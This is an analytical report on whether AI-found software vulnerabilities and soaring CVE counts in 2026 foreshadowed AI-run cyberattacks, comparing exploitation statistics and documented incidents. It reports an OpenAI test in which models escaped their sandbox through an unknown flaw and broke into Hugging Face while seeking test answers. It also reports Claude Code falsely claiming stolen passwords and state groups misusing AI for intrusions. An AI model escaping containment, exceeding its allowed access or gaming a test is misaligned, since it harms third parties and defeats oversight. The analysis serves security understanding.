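The share of serious flaws rose along with the total number of CVEs in 2026. It should have fallen if the flaws AI found in software generally were mostly minor, as they were in curl and OpenSSL.

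| Severity | Monthly average, 2025 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 332 | 1,814 | 1,439 |
| High | 1,302 | 5,231 | 6,556 |
| Medium | 1,970 | 4,110 | 6,949 |
| Low | 133 | 406 | 786 |
| Unknown | 246 | 691 | 1,493 |
| **Total** | **3,983** | **12,252** | **17,223** |
| **High or critical** | **41%** | **58%** | **46%** |

November's total was 13,240 above the 2025 average, and high and critical flaws made up 48% of the difference. The high and critical share still rises, from 44% to 51%, when records of unknown severity are left out.

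However, the share of CVEs rated high or critical has been falling since August. Their number also fell, from 8,492 in October to 7,995 in November, while the total still grew. The latest CVEs are therefore less serious on average than those from the summer.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing the types of vulnerability people find, which is consistent with the rise in total CVE numbers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google* that the flaws AI discovered were more likely to let an attacker run code remotely.

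Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) argues the opposite, that the share of critical flaws roughly halved as the total grew. Epoch's figures show no such fall since 2025. Critical flaws made up 8.3% of CVEs that year and 8.4% in November 2026. Their share of scored records fell earlier, from about 11% in 2022 to 9% in 2025.

CVSS scores can also exaggerate the danger, as with the flaw AISLE found that scored 9.1 but was rated Low by OpenSSL. The share of serious flaws also depends on which organisations publish CVEs. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel team, posting as gregkh (2026), complained that companies such as Apple and Microsoft request CVEs only for flaws they consider serious, while open-source projects have to report everything. If that is right, the share rises whenever large companies publish more, whatever their AI systems are finding. The totals are evidence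 against the idea that AI finds mainly minor bugs, but they do not show that the average flaw has become more useful to an attacker.

### The rise at 21 large organisations

The 21 notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 and 2,500 in July, according to Epoch AI (2026). Their highest monthly total before April was about 490, so the June total was roughly three times that and the July total roughly five times.

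Epoch AI's (2026) earlier version of the analysis put June's count at more than 3.5 times the record, which was then about 440. Epoch raised that record figure after CNAs added scores and amended old entries. Counts for recent months will probably change too, since nearly 1,500 of November's CVEs still lack a score.

The rise across all CNAs was much smaller. High and critical CVEs less than doubled, from a pre-April record of 2,926 in March 2026 to 5,421 in July. One likely reason for the difference is that about half of the 21 organisations had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing or otherwise. The figures for the 21 are therefore good evidence of what software makers can do with the best models, but they overstate how much had changed elsewhere by July.

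### Evidence that AI caused the rise

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The monthly CVE total then rose from 5,649 in April to 17,223 in November, without falling in any month. The time needed for patching would explain a delay of some months.

The rise began too early for the Mythos announcement to be its only cause, since the total had already jumped by a third in March. Epoch notes that Anthropic's partners were using Mythos before April, which may explain part of the early rise. But Poleg (2026), in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, finds that the rise at twenty large companies began in February. OpenAI also released strong models for security work in April and May. The timing therefore fits a rise caused by AI models in general better than one caused by Mythos alone.

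Several organisations have said that they used AI. VulnCheck's Garrity compared CVE numbers for the first months of 2026, up to May, with those for the same period of 2025:

| Source of the CVEs | Growth | Known link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 563% | Google built AI agents to search the browser |
| GitHub | 476% | No single cause; many reporters and projects |
| VMware | 181% | Its owner, Broadcom, had access to Mythos |
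| Apache | 170% | Access to Mythos; outside researchers using Claude |
| Mozilla | 157% | Searched Firefox with AI models from February |
| HPE | 132% | None cited |
| F5 | 114% | None cited |
| Palo Alto Networks | 37% | Used models from Anthropic and OpenAI |

Garrity warned that AI could not be shown to have caused every increase. The table supports this warning: HPE and F5 more than doubled their CVE counts without any known use of AI, while Palo Alto Networks used the best models and its count rose much less.

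Microsoft (2026) said in May that its AI scanning had found many of the flaws fixed in that month's updates and that outside researchers working with AI had found others. It gave the same explanation for its record release in July, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Kovacs reports that Oracle has said it uses Mythos and OpenAI's models on its products. These companies know how they found their flaws, which outsiders usually do not. But Microsoft also sells AI security tools, and crediting AI with finding more flaws makes it look better than saying its software has more flaws than it thought. None of the three statements gives the number of flaws that AI found.

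GitHub's figures come closer to ruling out other causes. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), four times as many vulnerabilities were reported across the site in January to March 2026 as in the previous 90 days. No reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the reports and no project for more than about 7%, so a single company's audit, like AISLE's of curl, cannot explain the rise. GitHub published these figures on 4 April, three days before the Mythos announcement, which suggests that the tools involved were already on sale.

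GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports that projects requested almost 4,000 CVE numbers from GitHub in May, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier. GitHub granted between 91% and 94% of requests throughout the surge, about the same as before, so projects did not simply start asking for CVE numbers on weaker grounds.

Much of the rise in the same data came from wider use. The number of people reporting flaws more than doubled while the number of reports quadrupled, so the average reporter sent less than twice as many reports as before. The number of projects with reports also more than doubled. AI is the most likely reason so many new people could find flaws, but much of GitHub's rise still belongs under the "targets searched" term of the count formula.

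### Other explanations for the rise

CVE numbers were growing long before AI could find many vulnerabilities. In Epoch's data, the monthly average nearly doubled from about 2,050 in 2022 to 3,983 in 2025, or about 1.9% growth a month. The number of CVEs issued by GitHub rose 35% in 2025. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* does not attribute any of that increase to AI, but it reports that 679 organisations requested CVEs from GitHub for the first time that year.

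If growth had continued at 1.9% a month, the total for November 2026 would have been about 5,400. The actual total was more than three times that.

Forecasters who knew the earlier trend also underestimated the rise. In February, FIRST, an association of security response teams, predicted 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673 (SecureWorld, *FIRST Forecast*, 2026). According to Trend Micro, FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 at mid-year. In September, experts expected 96,000 (Greig, *Google*, 2026). Epoch's monthly figures added up to 106,057 by the end of November, and another month like November would bring the year's total above the top of FIRST's original range.

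Growth in the number of CNAs, the organizations that assign CVE numbers, cannot account for much of the 2026 rise. The number of CNAs passed 400 in 2024 and 460 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025), an increase of about 15%. However, one new CNA that assigns many CVE numbers can raise the total more than dozens of small ones. Jericho's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (2026), written for the security company Flashpoint, partly links a jump of more than 6,000 vulnerabilities in 2021 to the arrival of Patchstack, a CNA for WordPress flaws. The total was slightly lower in 2022, so a sudden rise need not continue.

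The best-known rule change to raise the count came in February 2024, when the Linux kernel team became a CNA and began assigning numbers to thousands of bug fixes, on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug". This raised the totals for both 2024 and 2025, so it cannot explain why 2026 was so far above 2025. If anything, the higher 2025 total makes the recent rise look smaller.

Some CVEs are duplicates. Flashpoint's database covers every CVE, but it listed 44,146 vulnerabilities for 2025, about 4,000 fewer than the number of CVEs. Jericho blames people who collect CVE numbers by requesting several for one flaw, most often in hobby PHP programs and home routers. Google's researchers named Totolink, which makes router firmware, as one of a few vendors that account for many of the disclosures in 2026. By their count, monthly disclosures roughly doubled between January and August,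 from 5,045 to 10,740, while Epoch's total nearly tripled, so the size of the rise depends on the counting rule. But duplicates could explain the whole rise only if more than three-quarters of November's CVEs were worthless.

The amount of software to search has also grown. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists this among the causes of the rise, along with CNAs clearing their backlogs and the growing use of GitHub's advisories. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that did not exist a few years earlier, had 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026 by Kroah-Hartman's count, more than Oracle had.

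A thorough search of one product can add noticeably to the total. Chrome had 1,584 CVEs in the first half of 2026. If its count grew at the rate Garrity measured up to May, Chrome alone accounted for about 12% of the worldwide increase compared with the first half of 2025. AI very probably caused Chrome's increase, but outsiders can mainly conclude from it that Google decided to search its browser thoroughly.

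Large releases can distort individual months. Oracle issued 1,449 patches in July, compared with 309 in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Tenable's *Oracle July 2026 Critical Patch Update Addresses 1235 CVEs* (2026) counts 1,235 separate CVEs. The Record's *Microsoft smashes Patch Tuesday record for second successive month* reports that Microsoft fixed another 622 that month, more than triple its June record. These two releases may account for most of July's increase at Epoch's 21 organisations. Oracle now publishes updates monthly, according to its *July 2026 Critical Patch Update Released* (2026), which should make its later figures less uneven. Large releases cannot explain the continued growth in the worldwide total, which was higher in each of the next four months than in July.

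Increased searching is the alternative explanation that is hardest to separate from better AI. Epoch considers it almost certain that finding flaws has become easier, but says greater interest in finding them may account for part of the rise. The publicity around Mythos gave companies a reason to search their old code with whatever tools they had, and the resulting surge could end once they have worked through that code. Growth slowed to about 1% in November, after 14% to 26% in each of the previous five months, but one month is too short to show that the surge is over.

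### Empirical Security's search for a turning point

*Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, by the security data company Empirical Security, found much less evidence of an AI effect. The analysis, which appears to date from June 2026, tested statistically when the growth rate of CVEs had changed.

The company first counted the CVEs that all CNAs had published in each month since 2017. It used months because regular events such as Microsoft's monthly release make weekly or daily figures jump about. It then fitted a segmented Poisson model, which is suited to counts and allows the growth rate to change at certain points. With one such point, the model can be written as

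**log(expected CVEs in month *t*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *d* × max(0, *t* − *c*)**

Here *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets the growth rate before month *c*. After month *c*, the growth rate is *b* + *d*. Because the model uses a logarithm, its predicted percentage growth is the same every month until the rate changes.

Adding turning points to a model always improves its fit, even when they only capture noise. Empirical Security therefore compared models using the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalizes each added parameter. In the best model, growth sped up in October 2022, so AI cannot have caused the change, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the following month.

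A worldwide total can hide changes at individual CNAs, so the company also examined the 100 most prolific ones. It found a statistically measurable acceleration in the previous 18 months at 24 of them, while the others had grown steadily or declined. VulnCheck's numbers, for instance, had been accelerating ever since it became a CNA, so the company did not treat VulnCheck's recent growth as a response to AI.

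Empirical Security criticised analysts who pick a group of CNAs, add up their figures and attribute the spike to AI. This criticism partly applies to Epoch's figures for 21 organisations, many of which had early access to Mythos. But Epoch chose them by a published rule, and its total for all CNAs does not depend on that choice.

It is hard to interpret the acceleration at 24 of 100 CNAs without a comparison. That number would be unremarkable if 20 had accelerated in an earlier 18-month period, but striking if only five had. The count also gives a small CNA the same weight as GitHub, even though a quarter of the CNAs could be responsible for most new CVEs.

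From April to November the total grew by about 17% a month, compared with 1.9% a month between 2022 and 2025. If Empirical Security's model were run again with the data since June, it would almost certainly put another turning point in 2026. The October 2022 turning point would remain, as evidence that some of the growth had other causes. The worldwide total does not show how many CNAs have accelerated, and the number could still be well below half if most of the additional CVEs come from large CNAs. Empirical Security also acknowledged that its model assumes unrealistic exponential growth and is poor at prediction, so it could not have predicted the later rise.

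The total number of CVEs was a late warning sign of autonomous cyberattack capability. It was about 40% above the earlier trend in May 2026 and about 59% above it in June, but it had also been 61% above the trend in May 2024, a few months after Linux became a CNA, and that spike disappeared the following month. The total first clearly exceeded the 2024 spike in July 2026, when it was nearly twice the trend, 21 months after Big Sleep found its first flaw in SQLite.

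## Whether the signals came before real attacks

The worldwide CVE total rose too late to give much warning, but Big Sleep's first SQLite flaw and XBOW's rank came earlier. After these signals, attackers could have exploited the specific flaws that AI systems found, which exploitation statistics can show. They could also have used AI to run their own attacks, with or without new flaws, and the evidence for that is a small number of documented incidents.

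### How often attackers used the flaws AI found

Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-assisted discoveries on VulnCheck's merged list, or 1.3%, according to *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Because there were so few cases, the rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) of about 0.8% to 2.2%. The interval does not account for attacks that nobody noticed.

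Garrity compared this 1.3% rate with 1.4% for all vulnerabilities and concluded that AI-found flaws were no more likely to attract attacks. The 1.4% is the number of known exploited vulnerabilities that VulnCheck identified in the first half of 2026 (495) divided by the number of CVEs published in those six months (roughly 35,000). Attacks can begin years after a flaw is published, so some of the 495 are much older flaws, and the 1.4% is not the share of new CVEs that attackers used. The 1.3% counts only attacks on the 1,061 listed flaws, most of which are apparently recent.

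The 495 also include about 116 flaws that attackers were using on or before the day the CVE appeared. Defenders often learn of such flaws from the attacks, so an AI system could rarely have been credited with finding them. Without these 116, the ratio falls to about 1.1%.

A fairer baseline would follow one group of CVEs from publication. Garrity reports that attackers exploited roughly 200, or about 0.6%, of the CVEs from the first half of 2026 within 31 days. Verma found a similar baseline in an analysis for Securin, using a smaller list of vulnerabilities found by AI and a different list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs).

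| | AI-found flaws exploited | All vulnerabilities | How the second figure was calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, published comparison | 14 of 1,061 (1.3%) | 1.4% | KEVs of any age, divided by new CVEs |
| VulnCheck, first 31 days | – | about 0.6% | New CVEs exploited within 31 days, divided by new CVEs |
| Securin | 4 of 185 (2.2%) | 0.52% | 2026 CVEs known to be exploited, divided by all 2026 CVEs |

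VulnCheck's and Securin's rates for AI-found flaws are compatible, since the interval for Securin's four cases runs from about 0.8% to 5.4%. Only Securin found that attackers favoured these flaws, mostly because the two used different baselines. Attackers used AI-found flaws two to four times as often as other new ones if the baseline is 0.5% to 0.6%. The true difference may be smaller, because some of the AI-found flaws had been public for more than 31 days.

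AI companies and their partners mostly search software that many organisations use, and the AI-found flaws that attackers exploited include some in Windows and BeyondTrust's product. The baseline includes thousands of flaws in hobby projects that no attacker would bother with, so the comparison does not show that AI finds a more dangerous kind of flaw.

Google's data support this explanation. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the vulnerabilities Google considered likely AI discoveries could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributed the difference largely to where research programmes point their agents. It rated 39% of the AI finds Low Risk and 58% Medium Risk, compared with 69% and 28% of the others, which leaves about 3% of each group with higher ratings. The AI finds were therefore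 no more likely to be rated High Risk, as were 75 of the 141 flaws that Google saw attackers use between January and August.

Securin also found that 15.6% of AI-discovered CVEs had a public exploit, compared with 4.1% of all 2026 CVEs. One flaw in the web server nginx had 37 distinct public exploits in a little over a week. Counts of public exploits have become less reliable because people now use AI to produce exploit code that does not work. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that fakes are common for high-profile vulnerabilities, and that the most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers reject a GitHub repository is that it contains no exploit code. A well-publicised AI discovery is likely to attract such fakes, so publicity may explain part of the gap between the two percentages.

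Garrity reports separately that attackers had used one of the 126 flaws Anthropic found, CVE-2026-26980. One case is too few to distinguish Anthropic's finds from the rest, since a rate of 1.3% would give fewer than two.

### Why a low rate may not last

About half of the KEVs in the first half of 2026 were first known to be exploited more than 80 days after publication. Many of the vulnerabilities found by AI had not been public that long. Project Glasswing began in April, and Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak, two other AI systems for finding vulnerabilities, followed in May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). A CVE published on 30 June had been public for only four weeks when VulnCheck released its analysis on 28 July.

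Evidence of attacks also arrives late. VulnCheck (2026) notes that investigators often take months after examining an intrusion to reveal which flaws a criminal group used, if they reveal it at all, so Garrity's chart marks the most recent groups of CVEs as incomplete. Apart from corrections, the count of 14 can only rise. A fair comparison would require waiting until every flaw on the list had been public for the same period, such as a year.

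Prompt fixes lower the share of flaws that attackers exploit. Suppose attackers can exploit 40 of 1,000 flaws. If owners update slowly, attackers may use all 40, a rate of 4%. If automatic updates protect nearly everyone from 30 of them first, the rate falls to 1%, although the attackers are just as skilled. Many flaws found by AI are fixed promptly because the finder reports them privately or works for the software's maker. The first flaw Big Sleep found in SQLite never reached an official release, so attackers had almost no chance to use it.

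A low exploitation rate for flaws found by AI can show that disclosure is working, but it is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the same AI system without reporting the flaws. Even a high rate would not show that AI was carrying out the attacks, because a person can exploit a flaw that AI discovered.

### Known exploitation before and after June 2026

The number of CVEs attacked soon after publication hardly changed while AI credits multiplied. About 200 were attacked within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, apparently for equivalent half-year periods. Over six months, KEVs grew by 10% and CVEs by 45%. According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the ratio of KEVs to CVEs fell to 1.4%, from 1.9% a year earlier. It had peaked at 2.7% in late 2023. Most of the fall reflects the growth in published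 CVEs, so it does not mean that attackers became less active.

If attackers had been using AI to find large numbers of zero-days, more known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) should have shown signs of attack by the day they were published. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that 29% did in 2025, up from 23.6% in 2024. In the first half of 2026, the share was 23.4%, or about 116 flaws, slightly fewer than the 2025 average of 128 per half-year.

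Exploitation became faster overall, with the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of an attack falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication was steady, so the change probably came mainly from flaws that attackers began to use in the second or third month. AI could have helped attackers study published flaws and write exploits, but the median would also fall if they turned from old flaws to newer ones.

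The data for the second half are less reassuring. Google recorded 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. The 141 were only 0.23% of the year's disclosures. This rate is far below VulnCheck's because Google counts only flaws exploited in the year they were disclosed and uses its own evidence of attacks, which may miss many of the WordPress flaws on VulnCheck's list.

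Google attributes most of the growth to n-days, flaws that attackers exploit after disclosure, and suggests that AI may be making it easier to turn patches and announcements into exploits. But its own averages show a more even split. Of the seven additional exploited flaws a month, about three were zero-days, which rose from 8 a month to 11, and the other four were n-days.

The security company Rapid7 saw less cause for concern in the third quarter. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* that Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity. On average, attacks began three days after disclosure. This is much faster than VulnCheck's median of 80 days, but Rapid7 looked only at serious new flaws. Attackers could exploit 34 of them without logging in or tricking a user.

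Rapid7 found operational use of AI in 8% of the threat reports it followed. Christiaan Beek, who heads its intelligence work, said that many company boards confuse the "real explosion" in AI discovery of vulnerabilities with actual exploitation, "which hasn't materialized". Beek is right that attacks have not grown as fast as discoveries, but Google's figures suggest that attacks have grown. Neither company can tell how many attackers used AI without leaving a trace.

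### AI-run attacks and the dates of the signals

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

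The campaign relied mainly on standard open-source tools. Claude looked for vulnerabilities in the victims' systems and wrote code to exploit them, but Anthropic reports little advanced exploit development. The work resembled XBOW's on HackerOne more than Big Sleep's search of SQLite's source code. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, the kind of false result XBOW had built its validators to catch. Anthropic regarded such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

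The table below lists the main cases in which AI ran much of an attack, along with one planned attack that relied on an exploit probably written by AI. It excludes a case Anthropic identified in June 2025, in which an attacker used Claude, because people directed that operation throughout and the intrusions began with compromised remote-access connections.

| Case | Date | Part played by AI | New vulnerabilities needed? |
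|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign | Detected September 2025 | Most of the tactical work, with human approval | Flaws in victims' own systems; no zero-day in common software reported |
| Criminals' planned mass attack | Disclosed May 2026 | Probably helped find a flaw and write the exploit | Yes, one |
| JadePuffer ransomware | Reported July 2026 | The whole attack, according to Sysdig | Probably not |
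| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 2026 | The whole operation, during a test | Yes, several |
| Attacks with ARTEX and similar tools | From August 2026 | Whole stages of intrusions | Generally not |
| exploit_agent | Reported November 2026 | Finding patched flaws, writing exploits and running them | No |

The security company Sysdig says that an AI agent planned and executed a ransomware attack, which Sysdig named JadePuffer, without human direction (Constantin (2026), *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). The agent got in through Langflow, a program for building AI agents (Riley (2026), *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack*). It probably did not need a new flaw, since VulnCheck had already seen attackers exploit two published Langflow flaws that year. Rapid7 was more cautious than Sysdig in its summary of the following months, reporting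 that people still chose the targets and objectives in the cases it had documented.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the clearest case of AI using new vulnerabilities in an attack. OpenAI was testing several models on their ability to exploit software, with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw to escape their restricted environment, then combined stolen credentials with other unknown flaws to reach Hugging Face's servers. The models were looking for the test's answers. Willison dates Hugging Face's disclosure to 16 July and OpenAI's acknowledgement to 21 July.

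OpenAI set the models' task and supplied the computing power, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Like XBOW on HackerOne, they worked without the source code. The incident therefore comes close to the autonomous attack that vulnerability credits are supposed to be an early sign of. However, no criminal or government was behind it, and the computing budget may have been larger than most attackers could afford.

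The next table gives the number of calendar months between each signal and each case. A minus sign means that the case came first.

| Case | Big Sleep's SQLite find, Nov 2024 | XBOW ranked first in US, June 2025 | AI Cyber Challenge final, Aug 2025 | AISLE's 12 OpenSSL flaws, Jan 2026 | Mythos announcement, April 2026 | CVE total clearly above old peak, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, Sept 2025 | 10 | 3 | 1 | −4 | −7 | −10 |
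| Criminals' planned attack, May 2026 | 18 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| JadePuffer and Hugging Face, July 2026 | 20 | 13 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| ARTEX attacks, Aug 2026 | 21 | 14 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| exploit_agent, Nov 2026 | 24 | 17 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The signals from 2024 and 2025 preceded every case, but so did every other AI milestone from 2024, including those unrelated to security. With so few attacks, the order of events cannot show that a credit predicted anything. The gaps between signal and attack also range from one month to two years, so someone who took Big Sleep's find as a warning would not have known when to expect an attack.

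The large counts came too late to warn of the espionage campaign. AISLE sent OpenSSL the first report of its January batch only a few days before Anthropic detected the campaign. Someone at AISLE could therefore have seen the signal at about the time of the attack, but it was not yet visible to anyone relying on the CVE catalogue.

The signals were better early warnings of the Hugging Face break-in. AI systems had been publicly credited with finding new flaws in SQLite, websites and OpenSSL before OpenAI's models exploited new flaws to break into the company. Both required some of the same abilities. But the earlier credits did not indicate that a model would combine several flaws and move through two organisations' networks without being asked.

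### Attackers' own searches for vulnerabilities

Google's assessments of attackers changed quickly over the same period. According to SC Media, Google concluded in 2025 that state-sponsored groups' use of its Gemini model was mostly experimental and brought productivity gains, not new capabilities. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun using malware that used AI while it ran.

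In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first zero-day exploit that the group believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it widely against a popular system administration tool, but Google may have prevented this by alerting the tool's maker. The flaw let an attacker with a valid password bypass the second login check. It came from a mistaken assumption in the tool's logic, which fuzzers are poorly suited to find because it doesn't cause a crash.

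Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped find the flaw and develop the exploit. Its published evidence is stronger for the exploit. The script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented CVSS score, which suggest that a model wrote it, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code.

Groups linked to China and North Korea were also using AI to search for flaws. One posed as a security expert to get Gemini to examine router software. Another, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known CVEs and check exploits for them. Some attackers experimented with a Claude plugin built from more than 85,000 vulnerability cases that WooYun, a Chinese bug bounty platform, collected between 2010 and 2016. They used these old bounty reports to steer the model towards flaws it might otherwise overlook.

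These cases show interest and effort, but not how many new flaws the groups found. Google can see what people ask Gemini, but attackers who run models on their own computers are much harder to observe.

By November, Google had found exploit_agent, a set of AI agents that could work without a person, on an exposed server. The agents compare the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, find the flaw the patch corrected, write an exploit and run it (Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The server also held stolen data, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

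The system does not need a zero-day because it can use the patch to locate the flaw. Whenever AI finds a flaw that is then publicly patched, a tool like this can exploit it on computers whose owners have not updated. A rise in credits can therefore help cause attacks without being evidence of whether attackers' AI can find new flaws. Attackers can move quickly after disclosure. Google saw one group exploiting BeyondTrust's flaw within four days and five more within a week, though it did not say that they used AI.

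Other attackers have adopted ready-made tools. The FBI warned on 13 November that since at least August, attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI framework for penetration testing, against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Google said that such frameworks still "trade stealth for velocity", which makes them easier to detect. They mostly exploit simple flaws, unpatched systems and stolen passwords.

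Several of these discoveries depended on attackers' mistakes, such as leaving a server exposed. More careful attackers could have used similar systems earlier, so the gaps in the table may overstate how much warning the signals gave.

### How forecasters and evaluators read the signals

Irregular tests models' attack skills for AI developers. Its paper *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, apparently written in late 2025, treats the public records as evidence of a real change in ability. The paper cites Big Sleep's finds, the AI Cyber Challenge results and ten CVEs assigned to OpenAI's agent Aardvark. It also describes how Irregular's testing system, which was not built to find vulnerabilities, discovered three zero-days in two open-source projects.

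That last result is a good argument for reading credits as an early warning, because the same system was useful for both testing attack skills and finding real flaws. Most of the other evidence doesn't include failure rates. One exception is from May 2025, when the researcher Sean Heelan found a Linux kernel flaw with OpenAI's o3 model. Irregular says the signal-to-noise ratio was roughly 1 to 50. An attacker with that system would have had to check many false leads for each real flaw.

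Epoch AI similarly presents the CVE figures and the Hugging Face break-in as separate signs that AI's cyber capabilities had become significant. Neither CVE figure gave much warning of the break-in. Serious CVEs from the 21 large organisations Epoch tracks were already far above their previous record in June, but that was only a month earlier, and the worldwide total did not become clearly unusual until July. Epoch argues that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already suggested that models could carry out such an attack. If so, people following those sources needed the CVE count less.

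Garrity reads much of the same evidence as a measure of what defenders are doing. In this view, credits rose because software makers gained access to strong models and spent money searching for vulnerabilities, and the resulting patches may leave attackers worse off. This reading fits the steady number of early attacks, the low exploitation rate, and the finding that most of the AI-run attacks needed no new vulnerabilities.

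As long as defenders have better models than attackers, a jump in credits can show both that AI has become more capable and that the capability is, for now, mostly being used for defence. Whether the jump is also a warning depends on how soon attackers get comparable models, and the credits contain no information about that.

Exploited zero-days show more directly whether attackers have begun to catch up, because attackers must find or buy those flaws before a patch is released. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Google's count averaged 11 a month from January to August 2026, or about 88 in total, so the year will probably set a record. But 22 of those came in August, and the previous seven months averaged about nine a month, only slightly above the 2025 level.
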